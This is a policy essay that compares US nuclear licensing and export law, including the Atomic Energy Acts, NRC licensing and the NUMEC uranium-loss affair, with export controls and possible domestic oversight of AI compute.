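# Nuclear licensing and nuclear export controls as a precedent for governing AI compute

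## The proposal to learn from nuclear law, and the terms it uses

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI systems. A seller must get a licence to ship the best of these chips to China or any of several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, issues these licences. A company in the United States can buy, own and run any number of the same chips there without a federal licence.

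The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 revision each put nuclear material and reactors under strict federal control at home and restricted their export. Several writers on AI policy have asked whether that system offers a precedent for governing compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The contested part is the domestic half, namely whether the government should impose any duty to report, register or obtain a licence for large amounts of compute or for the models trained with it. Here, "domestic compute oversight" means any such duty.

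The gap widened in late 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a rule in force since 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the destinations that need a licence. The rule also covered overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The list already included about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

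Domestically, the US government has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported in October. The best known of the bills before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would apply to developers and their models, not to chip owners. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported that the bill was still under revision, while the leaders of both parties in the House supported writing chip export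 limits into the annual defence bill.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in full, the argument for learning from nuclear law runs like this:

1. A technology with both civilian and military uses, and with the potential for catastrophe, depends on a scarce physical input.
2. The United States once controlled such an input at home and abroad together.
3. The security hawks of the time, meaning those who put military strength and the denial of technology to a rival first, supported both kinds of control.
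4. So support for export controls on AI chips gives no reason to reject domestic compute oversight, and may give a reason to accept it.

The conclusion makes a modest claim and an ambitious one. The modest claim is that people can be tough on China and also favour rules at home. Some suspect that these positions conflict because domestic rules slow American firms. One clear case of people who held both positions is enough to answer that suspicion.

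The ambitious half of the proposal requires that the reasons for nuclear controls also apply to chips. A few kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whoever holds them, and that danger justified both guarding plutonium at Hanford, where the government made it, and refusing it to Moscow. People who favour chip controls may similarly think that enough chips let their owner build something dangerous. That worry applies to American owners too, at least where theft, accident and recklessness are concerned. But supporters may instead think that chips make a country rich and strong, and that a rival should have fewer of them. Someone who only wants America to have more chips than China has no reason to license American owners, and some reason not to. Actual policy mixes the two motives. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls since 2022 as an effort to keep Chinese companies short of compute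 for frontier models, in a struggle that is economic as well as military.

The scarcity of AI compute is also disputed. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, called the comparison "lunacy" in an interview covered in NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. He said China already has plenty of the kind of compute that trained Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers, so neither is neutral. Amodei's comparison is also looser than the argument needs, since a chip is at most like uranium, not a bomb. Still, if Huang is right about supply, controlling chips is less effective than controlling enriched uranium was,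 whether at the border or at home.

### Fissile material, chips and licences

Some uranium and plutonium atoms split when a neutron strikes them, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Material that can sustain this chain reaction is called fissile, and US law calls the controlled category "special nuclear material". Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. A plant that has reached 5 per cent has already done more than half of the separation work that a bomb requires.

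A reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat, usually to raise steam for a turbine. As it runs, it also turns some of the non-fissile uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant can later separate. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons therefore use the same materials and some of the same plants, so a law to control weapons also had to cover power companies.

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs many simple arithmetic operations, called FLOP, in parallel. The usual measure of the compute used to train a model is the total number of FLOP in the training run. In training, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of data, using thousands of chips at once. The finished weights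 are a computer file, which can be copied, unlike plutonium. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than the training took.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad, often for a stated use and with conditions attached. US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A domestic nuclear licence governs a holder or a facility rather than a transfer, and its conditions last as long as the holder keeps the material or runs the plant. An agency that can only license exports may know a good deal about chips that leave the country but very little about those that stay.

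### Three uses of the precedent

The proposal closest to the argument above is O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's address to the United Nations in December 1953. O'Keefe, a legal scholar who had earlier worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three linked commitments. They would regulate frontier AI development and deployment in their own territory. They would share the benefits widely, above all with states that would otherwise get little. They would also coordinate, using export controls on chips and cloud computing among other tools, to prevent states outside the agreement from undercutting it.

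The domestic part is fairly narrow. Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud compute to find the likely frontier developers. Developers would test their models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Models with those capabilities would face rules on whether and how their developers could deploy them, and all other models would fall outside the scheme. An intergovernmental body would issue the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Experts from that body would inspect, and member states would assess one another, as they do under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

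A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to chips. O'Keefe thinks this threat is credible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them.

O'Keefe starts with domestic regulation and adds export control to protect it, because development may move to laxer places if a state regulates alone. Current American policy has export control without the domestic regulation. O'Keefe's reason for wanting both does not depend on what anyone believed in 1946.

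He acknowledges the plan's weak points. AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows whether governments can verify how chips are used at a tolerable cost. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, but a government may well be lenient with a national champion. The nuclear precedent offers little help on that last point, because the American government owned the industry in its early years.

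In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the comparison of materials further. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that chips need intricate manufacture, much as uranium needs enrichment, and that the amount of compute shapes what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. Their evidence is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and scaling laws that have held over fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that vastly more compute makes a better model, but weaker evidence about two developers whose compute differs by a factor of two or three,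 because methods and data may then determine whose model is better. A licensing threshold has to distinguish between developers that close together.

Under their scheme, sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Firms with a good record could earn an exemption if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. The stated purpose is to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they classify the whole scheme as export control. It would probably have to cover domestic sales too, because a smuggler can buy a chip from a dealer in Texas, and an official who wants to know where every chip is must know about that sale. The United States already requires private holders of enriched uranium at home to have permission, in addition to controlling exports. If the comparison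 with uranium holds, it supports domestic record-keeping for chips, but it does not by itself support a licence for what their owners compute.

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw a lesson about commerce from the same history. Both study China at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the 1954 Act opened nuclear technology to private business under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which helped the United States innovate and lead safely in both civilian and military uses. They conclude that a country facing a great-power challenger and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralised rules that encourage commercial development.

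These two analysts, who are concerned with rivalry with China, accept federal regulation at home, which gives some support to the modest half of the precedent argument. But they mostly ask the regulator for clarity, and it would be a stretch to cite them in support of licences for compute. The agency they hold up as a model also had the job of promoting the industry it regulated, until Congress ended that arrangement with a 1974 law.

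### What an analogy can do

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear governance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives two examples from the AI industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as a guide, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for an international agency on the same scale.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. She kept studies that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. She excluded studies that engaged too little with any nuclear case, made no recommendation, or only wanted to extend existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

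The studies fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. The second is strategy between rival states, and the third is international institutions and agreements, where an "IAEA for AI" is a recurring proposal. Studies in the fourth area are newer and more optimistic, and draw lessons on risk management, liability and accident reporting from nuclear safety regulation, aviation and other risky industries.

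These authors list familiar differences between AI and nuclear technology. Software is intangible, AI develops quickly, private companies dominate it, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Even the chips, the part of AI most like uranium, give off no detectable radiation. Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful despite such differences, because supplying a template is only one of its uses. It can provide concepts, as when strategists adapt the theory of deterrence. It can serve as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI that freezes one country's lead may meet the same response. An analogy can also widen the range of options, since a proposal that serious people once considered is harder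 to dismiss as fantasy.

This is persuasive up to a point, but the method favours the result because a work that rejected the nuclear comparison and recommended nothing in its place would not have met the criteria for inclusion. Hatz also maps how authors use the analogy without testing whether their lessons are correct. She does repeat a warning from several of them that there has been only one nuclear age, with no control group to compare it against.

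Her distinction still helps with the argument from precedent. Nuclear history need only widen the options to show that hawks can consistently favour both kinds of control. To show that they *should* favour both, it has to work much more like a template, which makes the differences between nuclear technology and AI compute fully relevant. Her categories also reveal a gap in the literature. Studies of chips as a controlled input, including O'Keefe's, fall under international strategy and agreements, while the domestic studies concern safety practice. Neither group addresses whether domestic control of the input and control of its export belong together.

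### Questions for the comparison

Whether nuclear law is a useful precedent for governing AI compute depends largely on historical and technical details. One is whether the Atomic Energy Acts treated domestic and foreign nuclear activity as one problem, or Congress merely placed two policies in one statute. Another is whether anyone can count chips and measure the work done on them well enough for licensing to be meaningful, as inspectors can weigh plutonium. A reactor stays in one place and does one job, and it is not obvious whether the AI equivalent is the chip, the data centre or the model.

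Advocates of domestic rules may hope that these rules will make other governments more willing to accept American export controls, and the nuclear record can be checked for evidence of this. Differences in ownership may matter more. In 1946 the US government took ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, whereas private companies with shareholders and lobbyists bought today's AI chips. A licensing requirement that would mean some paperwork for a government agency may cause such a company to lose its lead over a competitor.

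Finally, who were the nuclear hawks, which controls did they support, and why? If they wanted domestic controls mainly to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, their example is relevant to the theft of chips and model weights, but much less relevant to concerns about what an American company might do with its own chips and models.

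## How the Atomic Energy Acts put domestic use and exports under one law

When Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Acts, it mostly treated domestic and foreign nuclear activity as a single problem of controlling who may hold material that can be made into a bomb. The best evidence is that several sentences in the Acts each require a licence both to keep something at home and to send it abroad. But the two kinds of control were never identical. In 1946 Congress banned exports of fissile material while allowing some possession at home, and in later laws it added conditions that applied only to exports.

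### 1946: the government owns the material

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it title to all "fissionable material" in the country, including any produced in the future. The term covered plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-235, and any other material that the AEC found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. A private laboratory that lawfully made a little plutonium would receive compensation, and the AEC could let the laboratory keep the material on its premises, but the AEC owned the plutonium.

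The AEC also became the only lawful owner of the plants that produced the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for an atomic weapon within a reasonable time. Private companies could still run the government's plants under contract, but they had to report to the AEC, accept frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get its permission before subcontracting any work.

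The domestic controls of 1946 already covered quantity, purpose and safety, as well as ownership. Researchers, doctors and licensed users could borrow fissile material, but never enough to build a bomb. The AEC had to take the material back from any borrower who ignored the agency's safety standards or used it for a purpose other than the one in the application.

Exports took up much less of the text. In one short list, Congress made it illegal to possess or transfer fissile material without the AEC's authorisation. The same list banned exporting or importing the material, or taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing it abroad, with no exceptions. The AEC could not have approved an export, because another clause forbade it to supply any foreign government, or anyone who meant to use the material outside American jurisdiction.

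The 1946 Act could ban exports in a few words because a federal agency owned all fissionable material, including plutonium, and was itself under orders not to send it abroad. Governments use export licensing to sort through requests from private sellers, and there were none. The ban on private exports mainly had to deter people who might steal the material or try to export what the agency had lent them.

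Congress required licences for some materials that private parties could own, such as the uranium ore held by mining companies, and it applied the same rule to domestic transfers and exports. Once uranium or thorium had left the ground, nobody could transfer, receive or export it without an AEC licence, except in quantities too small to matter. The AEC had to refuse any licence that it considered "inimical to the common defense and security". The same sentence of the statute therefore covered both a sale to an American refinery and a shipment overseas, with the same ground for refusal. If Congress had thought of export control as a separate policy, it would probably have set a different test for ore exporters.

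Section 7 likewise required a licence both to make and to export equipment that ran on fissile material, and to use the material itself, with exceptions for research and medicine. Before it could issue commercial licences, the AEC had to report to the President on the social, political, economic and international effects of each new use. The President then had to send the report to Congress, which had ninety days to consider it. Even with an export licence, the foreign buyer of an American reactor could not have obtained American fuel for it.

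Section 10 also prohibited exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. The ban applied even to allies such as Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb.

Congress loosened this part of the system first. *Public Law 235* (1951) kept the ban on exporting fissile material but let the AEC authorise Americans to help produce it abroad if the President determined that this would not harm the common defense and security. The AEC could also share restricted data on refining ore, developing reactors and producing fissile material, but not on designing weapons. Sharing data required a unanimous vote of the AEC's members and a written determination by the President, based on a recommendation from the National Security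 Council. The AEC then had to inform its congressional overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and wait thirty days. Three years later, Congress reused much of this procedure for exports of material and reactors.

### 1954: private companies enter, with licences

The 1954 Act allowed private companies to own and run reactors. When he signed it, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President* (1954) that the new provisions would eventually relieve taxpayers of the cost of the commercial side of atomic energy while protecting the public interest. Licensing then became the government's main way to control reactors it did not own.

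Under section 52 of the 1954 Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), the United States kept title to all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissile material. Section 53 let the AEC license others to possess it, so power companies in effect leased their fuel. The AEC had to set criteria for these licences based on the material's physical characteristics, quantity and intended use. Every licence barred the holder from passing the material on except as the Act allowed and from using it in a reactor outside the Act's terms, and required the holder to cover the government against any resulting damage. The AEC's terms also had to ensure that no user could construct a weapon.

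Sections 101 to 104 dealt with production facilities, which make fissile material, and utilization facilities, which use it in amounts or ways that matter for national security or public health. A power reactor is a utilization facility. Section 101 made it illegal to manufacture, transfer, acquire, possess, import or export either kind of facility without an AEC licence. Congress added "use" in 1956, and the U.S. Code now requires a licence to "transfer, acquire, possess, use, import, or export any utilization or production facility".

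This sentence is nuclear law's closest model for controlling domestic use and exports of AI compute together. Without a licence, a company that keeps a reactor in Ohio and one that ships a reactor to Japan break the same provision. BIS, by contrast, writes its chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and transfers to foreigners but not an American company's ownership or use of chips at home.

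Two further sections set the rules for licensing reactors. Section 103 covered commercial reactors, once the AEC had found in writing that a type of reactor was of practical value to industry. An applicant had to show that its project would serve a useful purpose in proportion to the material it needed, be equipped to meet the AEC's safety standards, and agree to hand over technical data. A licence could last up to forty years. Section 104 covered medicine, research and the demonstration of new reactors, which Congress told the AEC to regulate as lightly as it could. The same technology could therefore face lighter or heavier rules depending on its use.

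### Where the 1954 Act treated exports differently

An exporter also needed an agreement for cooperation between the United States and the buyer's government. Under Section 123, that government had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed security safeguards and would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose. It also had to guarantee that the material would not pass to unauthorised people or leave its jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed. The President had to approve the agreement in writing, and it then went before the Joint Committee for thirty days. An American utility needed no such agreement to buy a reactor. The difference makes sense because the AEC could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania and punish its owner, but abroad it depended on a foreign government's promises.

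The export rules for fissile material and reactors also differed. A private company could get a licence to export a reactor, but section 57 still banned it from exporting the fuel. Under section 54, only the AEC could send fissile material abroad, and only to a country with an agreement for cooperation. Congress allowed private companies to possess the material at home ten years before it allowed them to export it.

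Section 57 also covered know-how. Nobody could engage "directly or indirectly" in producing fissile material outside the United States except under an agreement for cooperation or with the AEC's authorisation. Because an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium as it runs, an American engineer who helped to build one overseas could come under this rule without shipping anything. The AEC could authorise such work if it determined that the work would not be inimical to "the interest of the United States". That phrase is broader than "common defense and security", so the AEC had more room to consider diplomacy and trade.

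The phrase "common defense and security" appears throughout both Acts, but Congress never defined it in much detail. The 1954 definition adds only that it means the common defense and security of the United States. The wording around the phrase made the test stricter for foreign cooperation, which had to benefit the common defense and security, than for domestic reactors, which had only to avoid harming it. The AEC had to refuse a reactor licence if issuing it would be *inimical* to the common defense and security. For an agreement for cooperation, the President had to determine that the agreement would *promote* the common defense and security and would not pose an unreasonable risk to it.

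Congress made a similar distinction for reactor components. The AEC could issue a general licence for domestic dealings in them, so companies did not have to apply individually. Before licensing exports of the same components, it had to determine that each export posed no unreasonable risk.

In 1954 Congress also made danger to public health and safety a separate ground for refusing a reactor licence. The 1946 Act had included safety standards for people who used the material, but its only general ground for refusing a licence was the common defense and security. Supporters of the 1954 Act could therefore back domestic licences out of concern about accidents, the Soviet Union, or both, and it is not possible to tell from the text which reason mattered most to any particular legislator.

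Sections 103 and 104 barred the AEC from licensing a reactor to a company that it knew or had reason to believe was owned, controlled or dominated by a foreigner, a foreign corporation or a foreign government. This domestic rule had a clear security purpose, because a foreign owner could learn from a reactor on American soil, or divert material from it, without any export. In 1956 Congress extended the rule in section 103, which covers commercial reactors, to individual foreigners, and in 2024 it made exceptions for investors from India and most of the rich democracies. Export licences alone leave the same gap for AI compute, because a foreign buyer may get what it wants from chips that never leave the United States.

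Congress gave the AEC stronger powers for emergencies. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back the fissile material it had distributed, and order the operation of a private reactor. The government would compensate the owner for any damage. Private companies entered the industry in 1954 on the understanding that the government could intervene again.

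### 1964: the government gives up ownership

For ten years after private companies began to own reactors, they could not own the fuel. Congress changed that with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 26 August 1964. According to notes in the U.S. Code (2010), the Act repealed section 52, ended the government's automatic title to the material, and deleted Congress's finding that government title was essential to the common defense and security.

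Congress kept the controls, providing in the same law that private ownership did not affect the regulatory powers of the government and the AEC. The Act's stated purposes, as they now appear in the U.S. Code, include government control of fissile material "whether owned by the Government or others". Section 57 had banned unauthorised possession of material that was "the property of the United States". Congress removed that condition and so extended the ban to all fissile material, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show.

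Private ownership of the fuel also changed how exports worked. A company that owned fuel might want to sell it abroad, so Congress needed a way to license exports it had previously forbidden. Section 53, in the U.S. Code's *Special Nuclear Material* subchapter, authorises licences to acquire, possess, own, import or export the material. This put domestic possession and export of the fuel under a single licensing provision, ten years after section 101 had done the same for reactors. Exports still have to take place under an agreement for cooperation.

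The government monopoly under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act makes it a weaker precedent for AI compute, where private companies already own the chips. The law since 1964 is a much closer precedent because private owners need licences both to hold nuclear material and to export it. However, those owners acquired their material from a government that already controlled it. Congress has never had to impose nuclear licences on a large private industry that had grown up without them.

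### 1974 and 1978: several agencies, one statute

*U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how badly the AEC's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, could clash. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The AEC's expert advisers warned that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC withheld their report from the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC then issued a conditional permit.

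Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of safety reports. The Joint Committee's staff considered dividing the AEC but thought it too early, and the AEC reached the same conclusion in a 1961 study. By the early 1970s opinion had shifted, and in 1973 the AEC's director of regulation told Congress that it was time to divide the agency.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is independent of the rest of the executive branch. The change took effect on 19 January 1975, according to an NRC compilation of nuclear statutes. Research and promotion went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. As Ponangi and Lutz explain, the Department of Energy authorises its own research reactors without an NRC licence, and the Department of Defense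 can do the same for military reactors if the President directs it to. Domestic licensing therefore mainly controls private and civilian owners.

The NRC also took over the licensing of reactor and fissile material exports, so the agency that licensed a reactor in Pennsylvania also decided whether a manufacturer could ship one to Spain. Congress complicated this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 10 March 1978. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the NRC cannot license an export of a reactor or nuclear material until the Secretary of State notifies it that the executive branch has judged that the export will not be inimical to the common defense and security. The Act also set export criteria, including that international safeguards apply to the material, that the recipient not use it in any nuclear explosive, and that the recipient not reprocess it without American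 approval.

The President can also overrule the NRC. Seven weeks after the 1978 Act, President Carter authorised a shipment of fissile material to India for which the NRC had not issued a licence. In his order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, he determined that withholding the fuel would be seriously prejudicial to American non-proliferation objectives. Congress had sixty days to object. No equivalent procedure exists for domestic reactor licences, which shows that exports had become a matter of foreign policy as well as safe custody.

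The agencies publish their detailed, binding rules on energy in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). They divide the work as follows.

| Activity | Main sections of the 1954 Act | Regulations | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running a civilian reactor in the United States | 101, 103, 104 | 10 CFR Part 50 | NRC |
| Holding or transferring fissile material in the United States | 53, 57 | 10 CFR Part 70 | NRC |
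| Exporting reactors or nuclear material | 53, 101, 103, 123, 126–128 | 10 CFR Part 110 | NRC, after the State Department reports the executive branch's judgment |
| Helping to produce fissile material abroad, including by sharing know-how | 57 | 10 CFR Part 810 | Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement |

The Commerce Department has a smaller role. Through BIS, it controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

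### One batch of reactor fuel

Suppose a plant in South Carolina has made a batch of fuel from uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. Uranium enriched even to that level counts as special nuclear material, so the plant's owner already holds an NRC licence under Part 70 to possess and process it. Doing either without that licence would be illegal, even if the company had not sold any of the fuel.

A power company in Georgia that wants to buy the fuel needs an NRC licence under Part 50 to operate its reactor and permission under Part 70 to receive and possess the fuel. The NRC usually includes the Part 70 permission in the operating licence. Before shipping, the seller must check that the buyer's licence covers this type and amount of material. If it does, the sale can go ahead without a new decision from the NRC, and the same licences cover repeated deliveries.

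Now suppose that the buyer is a power company abroad. The South Carolina plant still needs its Part 70 licence, and the sale has to pass several further steps:

1. The buyer's government, or a group of states to which it belongs, must have an agreement for cooperation with the United States under section 123. If there is none, the NRC cannot license the export.
2. The seller applies to the NRC for an export licence under Part 110. The application identifies the material, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use.
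3. The executive branch reviews the application, and the State Department sends the NRC its judgment on whether the export would be inimical to the common defense and security.
4. The NRC checks the export against the criteria in the Act, including international safeguards on the material and the buyer's promises about what will happen to it afterwards. It then makes its own finding on the common defense and security. It does not license the foreign reactor, which is the job of the buyer's own regulator.
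5. If the seller also wants to teach the buyer's engineers to make such fuel, it needs authority from the Department of Energy under Part 810. The licence for the fuel does not cover the teaching.

American control continues after delivery. The buyer generally needs American consent to send the fuel to a third country or to reprocess it after use to extract the plutonium. The NRC has no inspectors at the foreign plant, so enforcement depends on the IAEA and on the threat of ending future supplies.

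Selling a batch of Nvidia H200s to a data centre in Georgia would require none of these permissions. Shipping them to Malaysia would require a licence from BIS, but no statute makes BIS wait for an agreement for cooperation before issuing it. When a fuel company applies to export, the NRC already has the company's licence on file and a record of the material it holds, whereas BIS may have no earlier record of a chip dealer or its chips.

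## Counting the controlled input: fissile material and AI chips

The NRC knows how much fissile material a fuel company holds because it requires material accounting: the company must measure its stock, record every movement, and regularly check the stock against the records to detect losses. The AEC developed this method for government plants, but required much less of private companies until a plant in Pennsylvania lost track of what may have been enough uranium for several bombs. AI chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, but a chip count is less useful for judging what the owner can do.

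### The material balance

A plant begins each accounting period with a measured stock. When a delivery arrives, staff weigh it, analyse samples to find the share of uranium-235, and enter the result in the books. They do the same for everything they ship. At the end of the period they measure all the material on the site, including scrap and residues, and compare the total with the figure in the books. Nuclear accountants call the gap "material unaccounted for":

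*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments − known losses) − closing physical stock*

The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the figures for a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). From its start-up in 1957 to the end of 1966, the plant received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235 and shipped 19,865 kg, which should have left 1,885 kg, but it had about 1,625 kg on hand. The other 260 kg, or 1.2 per cent of receipts, was lost, some of it in known waste.

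Every plant has some gap between the uranium in its records and the uranium it measures, even if nobody steals anything. Uranium sticks to pipes and filters or leaves with the waste water, and every measurement has an error. These errors matter more at a large plant. If a plant processes 5,000 kg a year with a combined measurement error of half a per cent, its accountants cannot reliably tell a missing 25 kg from measurement error.

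The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. Inspectors can therefore compare the uncertainty in a plant's material records with a significant quantity, and at a big plant the uncertainty may be larger.

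### The missing uranium at Apollo

NUMEC processed government-owned uranium for reactor fuel. In early 1965, as the company was finishing a contract to make fuel for a nuclear rocket, AEC staff took a routine inventory at Apollo and found a shortage. Mattson, a former NRC official, explains this in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, gave Congress the figures in February 1966. NUMEC had received 1,012 kg of uranium-235 for the contract, returned 919 kg and still had about 32 kg. The remaining 61 kg, about 6 per cent of the delivery, was missing.

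In November 1965 the AEC sent its own accountants to reconstruct the plant's losses since 1957. They tested 731 air filters and 177 containers of combustible waste for uranium, and concluded that the plant had lost 178 kg of the 14,693 kg of uranium-235 it had received. They attributed 84.2 kg to known causes, including 58 kg in liquid waste, 14 kg in stack gases and 5 kg carried out on things like laundry and shoe covers. They could not explain the other 93.8 kg.

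The AEC theorized that NUMEC had underestimated its losses on job after job, and that the accumulated shortage came to light when the rocket contract ended and stocks were low. The company could not establish which uranium belonged to which contract. According to *Summary Notes of Meeting with Representatives*, the AEC's minutes of an August 1965 meeting, NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, said the company had no records of how many drums of buried waste came from the rocket work alone. Because investigators could not date each loss, they could not tell a single theft from losses that built up over eight years.

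NUMEC's loss rate of 1.21 per cent was about twice the next highest among the five companies Hollingsworth listed. But Nuclear Fuel Services handled more material, so its rate of 0.61 per cent meant a loss of 132 kg. The AEC said losses at other plants had raised no questions it could not quickly resolve. Losses at a rate that looks normal can still amount to several significant quantities if the uranium is highly enriched.

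Even the enrichment of NUMEC's missing uranium is uncertain. Hollingsworth wrote that the 178 kg ranged from slightly to fully enriched, but Mattson describes all of it as highly enriched, the kind needed for a bomb.

The AEC decided in February 1966 that it had no evidence of a crime and that the FBI did not need to investigate. But that same month, in an account Mattson reproduces, its senior staff told the commissioners that a company colluding with a foreign government could in theory ship out more material than its records showed. They said the accounting system might miss this because it relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility".

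Suspicion fell on Israel, where Shapiro and some of NUMEC's investors had close ties. In 1968 the director of the CIA asked the attorney general for a discreet investigation of Shapiro. The FBI tapped his phones and confirmed his contacts with Israeli officials, but it ended its active inquiry in 1969. In February 1976 a senior CIA official told the NRC that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel. *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) reports that an attorney general ordered the FBI to investigate the disappearance itself only after that, ten years after the inventory.

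In 1978 the General Accounting Office reported that it could not say whether anyone had diverted the material. FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) recounts that the CIA and FBI had refused to give the office documents. Shapiro denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him. The NRC later told the FBI that 337 kg would still be unaccounted for after the plant's next owner had dismantled it.

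Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, goes furthest, arguing in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* that the Israeli theft is beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence is environmental samples that the CIA reportedly took near Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1968, which are said to have contained uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent. Only the government plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium to that level, and it did so for naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed. A former NUMEC employee also told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen armed strangers loading canisters at the plant one night in 1965.

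But the CIA has never released its data on the samples. The rocket uranium was also enriched to only about 93 per cent, so a match would point to a different batch. A White House aide who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive", which still seems fair. Some of the uranium may never have left the area. *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that digging up the company's old waste dump may be the only way to find out.

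### From prudent businessmen to yearly inventories

The AEC deliberately trusted private companies with fissile material. In 1955 it considered requiring them to account for the material and guard it physically, but decided against specific rules. It reasoned that licensees, as "prudent businessmen", would look after valuable material they had to pay for if they lost it, and that severe criminal penalties would deter theft. Companies had to keep records, and later to report their stocks twice a year. The shipper and receiver both signed a form for each transfer, and a referee settled any disagreement between their measurements.

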